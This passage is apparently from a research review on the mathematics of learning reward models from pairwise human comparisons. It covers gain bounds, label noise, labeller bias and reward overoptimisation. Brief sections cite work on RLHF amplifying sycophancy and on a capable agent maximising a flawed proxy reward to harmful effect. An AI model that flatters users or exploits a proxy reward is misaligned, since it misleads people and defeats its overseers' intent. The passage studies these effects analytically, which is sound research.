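When the budget K is below log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, even a subset of two exceeds it. The policy then draws a random pair and chooses the better response with probability (1 + √K)/2, so the gain stays proportional to √K as K approaches zero.

When p = 1 and there are enough comparisons, comparing all pairs achieves a gain equal to the expected maximum of m normal draws. The table gives the theorem's upper bound and this achieved gain, both in units of σ. The last column gives a tighter upper bound, derived below.

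| M | Theorem's upper bound | Responses ranked | Gain from comparing all pairs | Tighter upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.69 | 244 | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 774 | 3.17 | 3.36 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59 | 2,449 | 3.49 | 3.66 |

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 300,000 to 3 million raises the theorem's bound by 8% and the achieved gain by 10%. The bound's leading term is σ√(2 log M), so doubling it requires quadrupling log M, or raising M to the fourth power. Starting from 300,000, that would take 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. Increasing the leading term by 10% would take about 14 times the original 300,000.

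The theorem's constant c guarantees much smaller gains than those in the table. The proof yields a value of at most 0.094, so the guaranteed gain at 300,000 comparisons is at most 0.25σ, although the construction actually gains 3.17σ. Aouad and colleagues also prove a sharper result for large budgets. As K and p√(2M) both go to infinity, the construction gains (1 − o(1))σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), where o(1) is a quantity that goes to zero.

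### The factor of √2

When K is not the limiting factor, the upper bound grows like σ√(2 log(pM)) and the lower bound like σ√(2 log(p√M)). For fixed p and large M, log(p√M) is about half of log(pM), so the upper bound is about √2 times the lower bound. The upper bound assumes knowledge of the rewards of all 2M labelled responses, while the construction used for the lower bound ranks only about √(2M) of them.

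Aouad and colleagues call the bounds tight because they agree up to this constant. This agreement depends on p staying fixed. If p shrank like M^(−1/4), the two logarithms would be three quarters and one quarter of log M, and the bounds would differ by a factor of √3.

Research on sorting explains why the construction needs so many comparisons. *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using $t$-Comparators* (2024) notes that a full ranking requires comparing every pair if all pairs must be chosen in advance. This is because two responses next to each other in the ranking could swap places without changing the result of any other comparison. *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (Braverman, Mao and Peres, 2019) reports that the number of comparisons also grows quadratically when the aim is only to find the top few items.

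When labels are error-free, no other design can come closer to the upper bound, even one that does not try to find the exact best response. Suppose the policy chooses response J, and let L be the gold reward of the best response that J beat. Even if we knew every other reward, we would learn from the labels only that J's reward is above L and, if J lost any comparisons, below the rewards of the responses that beat it. J's expected reward is therefore at most the mean of a normal draw known to exceed L, which is only slightly more than L when L is large.

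L cannot be very large, because J and the response it beat must both have rewards of at least L. A single response exceeds μ + xσ with probability roughly e^(−x²/2), but both members of a pair exceed it with probability only about e^(−x²). Among M pairs, the largest x for which this happens is about √(log M), compared with √(2 log M) for single responses. The gain thus grows like σ√(log M), the same rate as in the all-pairs construction, so the lower of the two asymptotic bounds is the accurate one for fixed p. At p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the best possible gain is between 3.17σ and 3.36σ, well below the theorem's 5.16σ.

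When p is below 1, comparing all pairs is no longer a good design. At p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, only about 8 of the 774 ranked responses are admissible, and the best of them gains 1.36σ on average. A better design compares a few responses with all the others, like the "pivot items" of Braverman and colleagues. With 55 pivots and 5,454 other responses, the same number of comparisons leaves about 55 admissible non-pivot responses. Choosing the one that beats the most pivots gains a little over 2σ. With the best number of pivots, the gain grows like σ√(log(pM)), and by the argument about pairs, no fixed design's gain can grow faster.

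Choosing pairs adaptively removes this limit. In a knockout tournament with error-free labels, each comparison eliminates one response, so 300,000 comparisons find the best of 300,001. The winner's expected gain is 4.62σ, close to the theorem's upper bound and far above anything a fixed set of pairs can achieve. This matches a classical result, cited in *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023), that finding the item of a given rank takes a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items. Two rounds of comparisons provide much of the benefit of full adaptivity. According to Braverman and colleagues, two rounds find the top items among n with about n^(4/3) comparisons, which raises the achievable rate to σ√(1.5 log M). Within this model, splitting the same number of labels into two rounds therefore increases the gain more than collecting ten times as many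 labels in a single round.

### How large to make the divergence budget

Aouad and colleagues use the theorem to advise letting K grow like log(pM). They argue that a developer would forgo available gains with a smaller K, and warn that with a larger one "we risk over-optimizing against the proxy". The theorem supports their claim about a smaller K, but not their warning about a larger one.

The proof uses a particular proxy, the *posterior mean*, which is the average gold reward of a response given all the labels. For any policy that bases its choice on the labels and the admissible set,

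$$\mathbb{E}[R_J] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(J)\big],$$

because averaging the gold reward over everything the labels leave uncertain gives r̂ by definition. Expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are therefore equal for every such policy. Raising K adds new policies to the permitted set and removes none, so the highest expected proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can the gold reward. Once the policy always picks the admissible response with the highest posterior mean, extra budget has no effect. The theorem thus describes a rise followed by a plateau, with no overoptimisation at any K.

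Scoring responses by their posterior means is a form of the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend as a remedy for the optimiser's curse. A reward model trained with the logistic loss does not necessarily output posterior means. Suppose it gives every labelled response the correct posterior mean but gives unlabelled responses widely scattered random scores. Mild optimisation still raises gold reward, because labelled responses with high posterior means gain probability. Strong optimisation concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, which are unlabelled and have an average gold reward of μ, so the gain returns to zero. The upper bound also holds for this proxy, but it does not show where the decline starts.

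In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a policy chosen without using the labels does no worse than the reference policy, because every response has the same expected reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from a related model but drop this feature. In their model, a policy with no information does fairly well, but a capable agent that optimises an uninformative reward does far worse. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which would merely fall over if it acted at random but might rearrange the world in harmful ways if it were superintelligent and maximised an arbitrary reward function.

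Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, fully optimising a proxy does worse than an uninformed policy unless the proxy contains a very large amount of information about the true reward. They also prove that with even a little information, there is a proxy for which limited optimisation beats the uninformed policy. Their result differs from the plateau because it makes a different assumption about the reference policy. A trained language model's typical response is much better than a typical string of words, so moving far from the model carries a risk that the assumption of equal expected rewards rules out. Marklund and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for language models in this respect, and it gives a reason to limit K that Theorem 2 does not.

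The rule is also too loose to set a specific budget, because it leaves the constant in front of log(pM) unspecified and nobody has a direct way to measure p. At p = 1 and M = 300,000, log(pM) is 12.6 nats, but the all-pairs construction reaches its full gain with log 774 ≈ 6.65 nats. More generally, the achievable gain is about σ√(log(pM)). Since σ√(2K) reaches that value at K = ½ log(pM), about half the suggested budget is enough for large M.

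Roughly doubling K, from 6.65 to 12.6 nats, raises the number of samples from about 2,100 to about 800,000 under the conventional formula for best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula overstates the divergence when draws repeat. For example, if the reference policy chooses uniformly among 774 responses, no policy confined to those responses can diverge from it by more than 6.65 nats, but the formula's value keeps rising with N.

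The distinction matters for interpreting the theorem's accompanying experiments, which stop at N = 8,192, or about 8 nats. At p = 1, log(1 + 2M) exceeds 8 once M passes about 1,500, and the theorem's upper bound then depends only on K. That bound would allow a peak gain that no longer depends on M, but Aouad and colleagues report growth up to 300,000 comparisons. This growth is compatible with the model if p is well below 1. It is also compatible with p = 1 under the tighter bound, because 3.36σ is still below the 4σ that 8 nats allow.

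### What independent rewards leave out

The proof of the comparison limit uses the independence of rewards once, to assign an expected reward of μ to every unlabelled response. This in effect treats the reward model as a lookup table. Real reward models score responses they were not trained on, and they are useful only because labels on some responses help predict the rewards of others.

Two features of the experiments by Aouad and colleagues show how far the literal model is from practice. First, they tested on fresh responses to 128 prompts that did not appear in training. None of those responses had a label, so a lookup table would have gained nothing. Second, their training pairs were disjoint, with each response in exactly one comparison. With independent rewards, the winner of a single comparison is worth 0.56σ more than average, and adding more disjoint pairs cannot raise the gain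 above that. The lower bound relies on comparing each response with hundreds of others, so its mechanism was absent from their data. If the measured gains follow √(log M), the theorem can suggest that form, but the explanation must involve what responses have in common.

Similarity between responses can remove the limit set by the number of comparisons. Suppose that gold reward depends only on length, and the only unknown is whether readers prefer longer or shorter answers. A single error-free comparison between answers of different lengths shows which they prefer. The policy can then pick the best response to any prompt, so only K limits its gain, and √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) is not an upper bound.

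Similarity also creates a risk of shared errors. If a reward model overrates very long answers, as in the earlier example, it overrates unlabelled ones too, and optimisation moves the policy towards them. This risk is absent when rewards are independent, because the labels then give no evidence about whether an unlabelled response is good or bad.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem has the same limitation, since an agent can't generalise across outcomes whose rewards are independent. They extend the result to a simple form of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. They think this assumption is unlikely ever to hold exactly and use it to approximate groups of similar outcomes.

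The same device works for the comparison limit. M pairs involve at most 2M cells, so the upper bound keeps its form if p becomes the probability that a cell contains at least one admissible response. That probability can be much larger than the chance that a particular response is admissible. Old labels can still help on a test prompt whose responses are all new. The bound therefore remains logarithmic even with perfect generalisation within groups, provided that there are many more groups than the comparisons can rank. With a fixed number of groups C, about C²/2 error-free comparisons determine the whole ranking, and further labels add nothing. Models in which responses share continuous features, as in the length example, give different curves in M.

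## Theory: what label noise does to the bound

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain grows like √(log M) when labels are error-free. Their Theorem 3 gives the same growth rate for labels with Bradley–Terry noise, but it guarantees very little at realistic dataset sizes. It also doesn't cover uniform label flips or systematic label error, which have different effects.

### The theorem for Bradley–Terry noise

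The model is the same as for error-free labels, except that each label now follows the Bradley–Terry formula with noise scale β. The upper bound on the gain is still σ√(2 min{K, log(1+2pM)}), by the same proof. The limit set by K doesn't involve the labels, and the limit set by M already assumes that the policy knows the exact reward of every labelled response.

The lower bound again holds for at least one well-designed dataset, provided that p√(2M) is at least 4:

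$$\Delta \ge c(\beta/\sigma)\,\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

The constant is positive and depends only on β/σ, the noise scale relative to the spread of gold rewards.

The dataset is the same as in the error-free proof, with m = ⌊√(2M)⌋ responses and one comparison for every pair. Noisy labels can contradict each other (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so they don't directly give a ranking. Aouad and colleagues score each response by its *win rate*, the share of its m − 1 comparisons that it wins. A response with a higher gold reward has a higher expected win rate, and averaging over its opponents reduces the random error. With 300,000 comparisons, m is 774 and the standard deviation of a win rate is at most 0.018. The policy picks the admissible response with the highest win rate, or the highest in a random subset if K is small.

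For any fixed β/σ, the reward this choice loses goes to zero as m grows, so in the limit of large budgets the construction gains as much from noisy labels as from error-free ones.

### What the guarantee is worth at 300,000 comparisons

The proof bounds the expected loss from choosing by win rate instead of by gold reward. With r = β/σ and L = log m, the bound in units of σ can be written as

$$\frac{\eta_m}{\sigma} = 8\sqrt2\;r\,\sqrt{\frac{L}{m-1}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{4\sqrt L}{r}\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{32\,(1+\log 2+L)}{m}}.$$

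Aouad and colleagues' noisy-label experiment gives a realistic value of r. Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels, which corresponds to r ≈ 1.5 if rewards are normally distributed. They do not evaluate the bound at this value, but putting r = 1.5 and m = 774 into their formula gives a loss of up to 1,528 standard deviations. The gain with error-free labels is only 3.17 standard deviations, so the asymptotic result guarantees nothing at this size.

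By the same arithmetic, the asymptotic regime begins only at very large M. At r = 1.5, the loss bound rises until M reaches about 33 million and drops below the error-free gain only when M exceeds 10³². Less noise makes the bound worse. At r = 0.5 and m = 774, it is about 480 million standard deviations, and no value of r brings it below 30.

For small datasets the proof uses a different policy, which draws a random pair of admissible responses and follows the pair's single label. At r = 1.5 this gains 0.28σ, compared with 0.56σ for an error-free label. This fallback is partly why the theorem's constant is positive at every M.

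These numbers are huge because the proof is loose, and they are not estimates of the real loss. To convert an error in win rate into an error in reward, the proof divides by the rate at which win rate rises with reward. It uses the lowest possible rate, which would apply if every opponent were 10.3σ away. For a response near the top, the actual rate is more than 400 times as high. The proof also allows for an error in each win rate of about 11 times its actual standard deviation.

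A rough calculation with typical values gives a very different result. Near the top, the random error in a win rate corresponds to an error of about 0.16σ in gold reward. In the Gaussian theory of best-of-N, this means a correlation of 0.987 between score and gold reward, which reduces the expected gain by about 0.04σ, from 3.17σ to about 3.13σ, even though a third of the labels are wrong.

### The price of uniform flips

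Suppose that a labeller would prefer the better response with probability P, and that a uniform flip then reverses the label with probability ε. The observed probability is

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).$$

Flipping labels at a rate ε multiplies the labeller's apparent preference by 1 − 2ε. The random error in an average of M labels falls as 1/√M, so restoring the original precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or four times as many at a flip rate of 25%.

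Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive this factor for direct preference optimisation with a modified loss. If ℓ⁺ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and ℓ⁻ the loss for the opposite label, the modified loss is

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell^+ - \varepsilon\,\ell^-}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on the unflipped label, so flips no longer bias training. At a flip rate of ε = 0.25, the corrected loss is 1.5ℓ⁺ − 0.5ℓ⁻, where ℓ⁺ is the loss on the recorded label and ℓ⁻ is the loss on the opposite label. The same correction works for reward models.

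Their result requires a known flip rate, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features (up to normalisation), and a reference policy whose responses vary in all of those features. Chowdhury and colleagues say "roughly" because the result compares two upper bounds on error. The factor is accurate for close pairs but too low for clear ones. If labels would otherwise favour the better response 95% of the time, a 25% flip rate raises the number of comparisons needed for the same precision about 17-fold, because such labels hardly vary without flips.

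A model trained with the uncorrected loss can still rank responses well. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse models trained for a limited number of steps on two clusters of examples with opposite preferences. If the clusters are well separated, the model misranks almost no new pairs until the flip rate comes within about √(log N/N) of one half, where N is the number of training examples. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the distance between the flip rate and one half therefore requires about four times as much data, which is the same inverse-square relation.

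If flipped labels only reduce the effective number of comparisons, they reduce the gain very little under the square-root-logarithmic law. The table shows the effect for 300,000 comparisons when the gain is strictly proportional to √(log M).

| Flip rate | Comparisons needed for the same precision | Error-free equivalent of 300,000 | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 192,000 | 98% |
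| 25% | 4 times | 75,000 | 94% |
| 40% | 25 times | 12,000 | 86% |
| 45% | 100 times | 3,000 | 80% |

The percentages depend on the law having no constant term. The curves that Aouad and colleagues fit to their experiments have the form a + b√(log M), where a is a constant. On such a curve, losing three quarters of 300,000 comparisons eliminates about a fifth of the improvement between 600 and 300,000.

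### Errors on close pairs and on clear pairs

At the same error rate, Bradley–Terry noise reduces reward less than uniform flips do, because its errors fall mostly on pairs with similar rewards. When 10% of labels are wrong, the average reward gap in a mislabelled pair is 0.30σ under Bradley–Terry noise and 1.13σ under uniform flips. A policy that picks between two random responses by following one label then loses 5% of its expected gain under Bradley–Terry noise and 20% under uniform flips. When a third of labels are wrong, it loses 50% under Bradley–Terry noise and 67% under uniform flips.

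When many comparisons are combined under Bradley–Terry noise, we can also estimate how good a response is from how often it loses to weaker opponents. At r = 1.5, a response 2σ above average beats an average one 79% of the time, and one 3σ above average wins 88% of the time. If the labels are instead correct except for uniform flips of one third, both responses win 67% of the time, so we can't distinguish them by comparing them with average opponents.

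In the all-pairs dataset, with 774 responses and a third of the labels wrong, choosing the response with the highest win rate gains about 3.1σ under Bradley–Terry noise but only about 2.2σ under uniform flips. A method that gave more weight to comparisons among the leading responses would recover part of the difference. Still, the inverse-square rule can underestimate the loss from uniform flips, since it implies a loss of only 9% under the square-root-logarithmic law.

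Real labels probably contain both kinds of error. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single error rate is the wrong model, because annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. That pattern resembles Bradley–Terry noise. They also mention that inattentive crowdworkers answer at random, which would produce errors on clear pairs too.

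### Repeating a comparison or adding a response

When labels are noisy, a developer has to divide the budget between measuring the same responses more precisely and adding new ones. If the labels were error-free, repeating a comparison would add no information.

*Spectral MLE* (Chen and Suh, 2015) shows that identifying the top few of n items exactly under the Bradley–Terry model takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n/Δ², if the pairs are random and chosen in advance. Here Δ measures the gap between the last item in the top group and the first one outside it, so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. The condition depends on the total number of comparisons per item, so ten labels of one pair count the same as one label against each of ten opponents. The comparisons must still link all the items, because otherwise the scores of separate groups can't be compared.

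A policy does not need to find the exact best response. If the two best responses differ by 0.1σ, choosing the second-best loses only 0.1σ, but telling them apart takes about nine times as many comparisons as it would if they differed by 0.3σ.

Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, need fewer comparisons because they accept a near-best item, one that would beat the best with probability at least 1/2 − t, where t is the tolerance. Their method is a knockout tournament that chooses each round's pairs after seeing the previous results and repeats each comparison until the winner is clear or the number of labels reaches a cap. The cap for one pair is log(2/δ)/(2t²), where δ is the failure probability, or 738 labels when t and δ are both 0.05.

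The tournament repeats comparisons more in later rounds, where few items remain and a mistake is more likely to eliminate a very good one. The number of pairs halves each round, while the repeats per pair grow by a factor of about 1.6, apart from a logarithmic term. So for a given tolerance and failure probability, the total number of comparisons is proportional to n, as in the error-free case. Falahatgar and colleagues show that no method can improve on this total by more than a constant factor.

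Neither paper calculates expected reward, but the Gaussian theory gives an approximate answer for pairs chosen in advance. Suppose that n responses each take part in d = 2M/n comparisons, and that the resulting scores have an error variance of τ². The gain is then about

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma\,m_n}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2/\sigma^2}},$$

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Adding responses raises m_n slowly and raises τ² in proportion to n. For 300,000 comparisons at r = 1.5, the two effects balance when the error variance is about a sixth of the reward variance. At that point, 10% more responses would raise m_n by 0.7%, and the extra error would cancel the increase. If the error variance is larger than this, further comparisons of the same responses are worth more than new responses.

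The best design has about 4,000 responses with 150 comparisons each and gains roughly 3.4σ, compared with 3.1σ for 774 responses with 773 comparisons each. With error-free labels, no set of 300,000 pairs chosen in advance can gain more than 3.36σ, so having a third of the labels wrong barely reduces the gain here.

As M grows, Bradley–Terry noise even becomes an advantage for pairs chosen in advance. The win-rate argument of Aouad and colleagues still works if each response is compared with far fewer than m − 1 others, provided that number grows fast enough. Nearly all of the growth in M can then come from adding responses, and at p = 1 with a large K the gain approaches σ√(2 log M), the rate of the theorem's upper bound. Error-free labels allow a gain of only σ√(log M), because they reveal which response is better but not by how much.

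This advantage depends on labels following the Bradley–Terry formula even when the gap is large. Uniform flips of error-free labels provide no information about the size of the gap, so the error-free limit applies to them too.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Systematic label error changes what the reward model learns, however many labels it has. Suppose that each response has two independent features, quality q and length ℓ, both with a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. Gold reward is q alone, but the labellers judge by q + bℓ, where b is a length bonus. With unlimited comparisons, the proxy becomes q + bℓ, and its correlation with gold reward is

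$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}.$$

If b = 0.5, the correlation is 0.89, so 11% of the gain is lost at any given divergence. If b = 1, the loss is 29%. With Bradley–Terry noise of β = 1 and a true bonus of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated bonus is about 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.002 after a million.

The length bonus of 0.5 mislabels only 15% of comparisons that would otherwise be labelled correctly. Under the inverse-square rule and the square-root-logarithmic law, random flips would have to affect about 36% of 300,000 labels to do the same damage. Collecting about 12 times as many comparisons would make up for those flips, but no number of comparisons from the same labellers would remove the length bonus.

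Optimisation also makes the responses longer. Exponential tilting with strength λ shifts average quality by λ and average length by λb, where b is the covariance between length and the proxy reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same mechanism for agreement with the user's stated views. In that analysis, a covariance between agreement and the learned reward under the reference policy determines whether optimisation makes the model agree more.

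Averaging over more labellers helps only if their biases differ. The paper suggests that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, so a misconception they share with the user biases their labels in the same direction. It conjectures that the policy would be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also label the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working under sustained strain could also cause a shared bias by changing what raters reward.

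The comparisons alone can't reveal such a bias. Labellers who wrongly reward length produce the same data as labellers for whom length is part of quality. Correcting the bias therefore requires outside knowledge of which feature labellers wrongly reward. *BA-DPO* (2026) corrects for a feature that the developer names beforehand, and cites evidence that correcting for length alone leaves a bias towards certain response formats.

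If length carries some information about quality, removing its influence on the reward also removes that information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered the reward model's accuracy on preferences.

The loss is worse if excess length is harmful and the labellers don't notice. Suppose gold reward is q − 0.2ℓ² while the labellers judge by q + ℓ. Tilting towards q + ℓ with strength λ changes gold reward by λ − 0.2λ², at a divergence of λ² nats. The gain peaks at 1.25 with a divergence of 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. Tilting towards q alone would gain 3.5 with the same 6.25 nats. Even with unlimited comparisons, tilting towards the biased proxy can't gain more than 1.25.

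## Theory: models that predict a ceiling

The square-root-logarithmic law has no ceiling in M. If the divergence budget K is large enough, more comparisons always add some gold reward, because rewards are independent and any new response might be exceptionally good. Other models drop the independence assumption, and in several of them the gain levels off. If responses share features, a limited number of comparisons can reveal the whole reward function. If labels record which response is better but not by how much, the gain can stop short of the optimum however many labels there are.

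### Rewards built from shared features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the gold reward is a weighted sum of d features:

$$r(x,y) = \theta^{\top}\phi(x,y).$$

The feature function φ is known, and only the weights θ must be learned. In a language model, φ would typically be the network without its last layer. All responses share the same weights, so comparing two responses also gives information about every other response.

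The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the estimate θ̂ minimises the pairwise logistic loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{M}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i v_i^{\top},$$

where vᵢ is the difference between the two feature vectors in pair i and C is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gaps in the training pairs. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the number needed for the same error.

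For a new pair with feature difference v, the error can be larger by a factor of up to √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Suppose length is the only feature and the answers in the training pairs typically differ by 0.1 standard deviations. For two answers that differ by 2 standard deviations, the factor is 20. The *coverage condition* of Zhu and colleagues requires this factor to stay moderate only for the responses of the best policy, so the data need not cover bad responses well.

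This condition is not enough for a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases that meet the condition, such a policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every M above 1. The same problem occurs in a small example where responses A, B and C have gold rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the noise scale β is 1. The data contain M − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of C with B. C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the logistic loss keeps falling as C's score rises, so training pushes the score as high as it can go. The policy then picks C, whose gold reward is 2 lower than A's. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.54, however often the data compare A with B.

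The remedy is *pessimism*, choosing the response whose reward is highest under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. C has only one comparison, so its reward could be very low, and the pessimistic policy picks A. In general, let w(y) be the largest plausible error in the estimated reward of response y. The chosen response has a true reward of at least its pessimistic estimate, which is at least as high as the best response's pessimistic estimate. That estimate is at most 2w(best) below the best response's true reward. The loss is therefore at most 2w(best), which depends only on how well the data cover the best response. Under the coverage condition, this bound is of order √(d/M).

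The plain estimate fails only if part of the response space stays poorly covered as M grows. If C appeared in 1% of the comparisons, about 300 out of 30,000 would include it, enough to show that it is worse than B.

### How fast the gain approaches its ceiling

Once the weights are known, further comparisons can't improve the learned reward. At a given K, the ceiling is the gain from optimising the gold reward itself, which is at most σ√(2K) for normally distributed rewards.

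In a typical case, the gap between the gain and this ceiling shrinks faster than √(d/M). Suppose that the features are independent standard normals under the reference policy, and that Bradley–Terry noise makes a third of the labels wrong. The error in the weights acts like the independent error in the Gaussian theory of best-of-N, with a variance of about 5.4·d/M times that of the gold reward. The gain at a fixed N or K is about 1/√(1 + 5.4·d/M) of the ceiling. With 1,000 features, the gain is 92% of the ceiling at 30,000 comparisons and 99% at 300,000, so under these assumptions a developer with 300,000 comparisons has little reason to buy more labels.

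Real rewards probably depend on a very large number of features of unequal importance. If the j-th most important feature contributes reward variance in proportion to j^(−(1+a)) for some a > 0, M comparisons can resolve roughly the first M^(1/(1+a)) features, and the unexplained variance falls like M^(−a/(1+a)). The gain then follows a *saturating power law*,

$$\Delta(M) \approx \Delta_\infty - A\,M^{-\alpha},$$

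with α = a/(1+a). At a = ¼ the exponent is 0.2, so reducing the remaining shortfall by half takes 32 times as many comparisons.

The ceiling is lower if the reward model's features cannot fully express the gold reward. With features that capture 80% of its variance, the correlation between proxy and gold reward cannot exceed 0.89, which reduces the gain by 11% at any M. A larger reward model might raise this ceiling, but more comparisons would not.

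### Errors on rare responses

The typical case assumes that a reward model's errors are spread evenly over responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what happens if they are not. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error under the reference policy,

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))^2\big],$$

and the coverage of a target policy π* by

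$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A larger C means worse coverage. If the target policy always gives one response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 draws, C is 10,000.

They prove that for any selection method and any C of at least 16, there are a gold reward, a reward model with error ε and a target policy with coverage at most C for which the method falls short of the target by at least ¼√(Cε²). This happens because errors on rare responses barely affect the average error. A response with probability q adds only q times its squared error to ε², so its error can be as large as ε/√q. With ε = 0.01, a one-in-10,000 response can have an error of 1, and with C = 10,000 the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25.

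Best-of-N makes rare responses more likely. Its own value of C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the chosen response is at most √(Cε²), or about ε√(N/2). This bound grows like √N, while the gain from selection grows only like √(log N). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a threshold. Even with the best N, it matches the optimal guarantee only if the ratio π*/π₀ is bounded for every response, not just on average.

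They also propose a pessimistic alternative to best-of-N that uses rejection sampling to penalise C itself, whereas a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Moving all probability to the one-in-10,000 response raises C from 1 to 10,000 but raises the KL divergence only from 0 to 9.2 nats. The method achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor and does not deteriorate as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N with an OpenAssistant reward model rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off.

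These bounds don't give ε as a function of M, but judging by the linear model, it falls like 1/√M. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, best-of-N gains at least m_N − 2ε√(N²/(2N − 1)), wherever the errors lie, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The factor of 2 covers the errors on both the chosen response and the truly best one.

| Error ε | Relative number of comparisons | Best N for the guarantee | Guaranteed gain |
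|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 35 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.9 |

For large M this guarantee grows like √(2 log M), as in the square-root-logarithmic law, although the rewards here are not independent. Measured gains that follow √(log M) would therefore not show that the explanation by Aouad and colleagues is right, because a reward model that is accurate on common responses and unreliable on rare ones could also cause them.

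### What rankings leave out

Even error-free labels do not record how much better the preferred response is. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this can cause a loss that remains even with unlimited comparisons. Their example has three queries and three strategies for answering them. With one choice of values, the utilities are as follows.

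| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Ranking points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The model in this example cannot tell the queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all three. C is the best choice because it is nearly as good as the winner on every query. The ranking points follow the Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule, so RLHF selects A.

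No other rule would solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, every comparison would have the same result as before, but A would be far better, with a total of 2 against 0.3. An algorithm that uses only comparisons must make the same choice in both cases, and that choice will be wrong in one of them.

For their general theorem, Zhao and colleagues describe a language model as a set S of strategies learned in pretraining, together with a rule that assigns each query to an internal representation and each representation to a strategy. Further training can change the assignments but cannot add strategies. Labels are error-free and available for every query and every pair of strategies. If there are far more queries than strategies or representations, then for any algorithm there is a utility function with

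$$\frac{\text{expected utility of the best assignment}}{\text{expected utility of the learned assignment}} \ge \Omega\big(\sqrt{|S|}\big),$$

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

The proof uses a construction from voting theory. Take 100 strategies and divide the queries into ten equal groups that the model can't distinguish, with a different strategy ranked first in each. Under any rule, even a random one, at least one of these ten winners has no more than a 10% chance of being picked. Suppose that for this winner's group, the first choice is worth 1 and everything else 0, while for all other queries the 100 strategies are worth almost exactly 0.01 each. That winner has an average utility of 0.109, and the rule achieves at most 0.019, so the ratio is nearly 6.

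The proof uses worst-case utilities, so √|S| does not estimate the loss on ordinary tasks. The result also assumes that the model must treat different queries alike. Best-of-N ranks the responses to each prompt separately, so with a correct ranking it always picks the best one and never trades one prompt against another. The gap applies to training that changes the model itself, or to a divergence budget shared between prompts.

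Labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula can remove the gap, because repeating a comparison enough times shows how large the reward difference is. Zhao and colleagues accept this but doubt that real labelling errors follow the formula closely enough. They also prove that a gap of order |S| remains under a similar formula, in which a response with utility u₁ beats one with utility u₂ with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Doubling both utilities does not change this probability, so the labels don't show which queries matter most.

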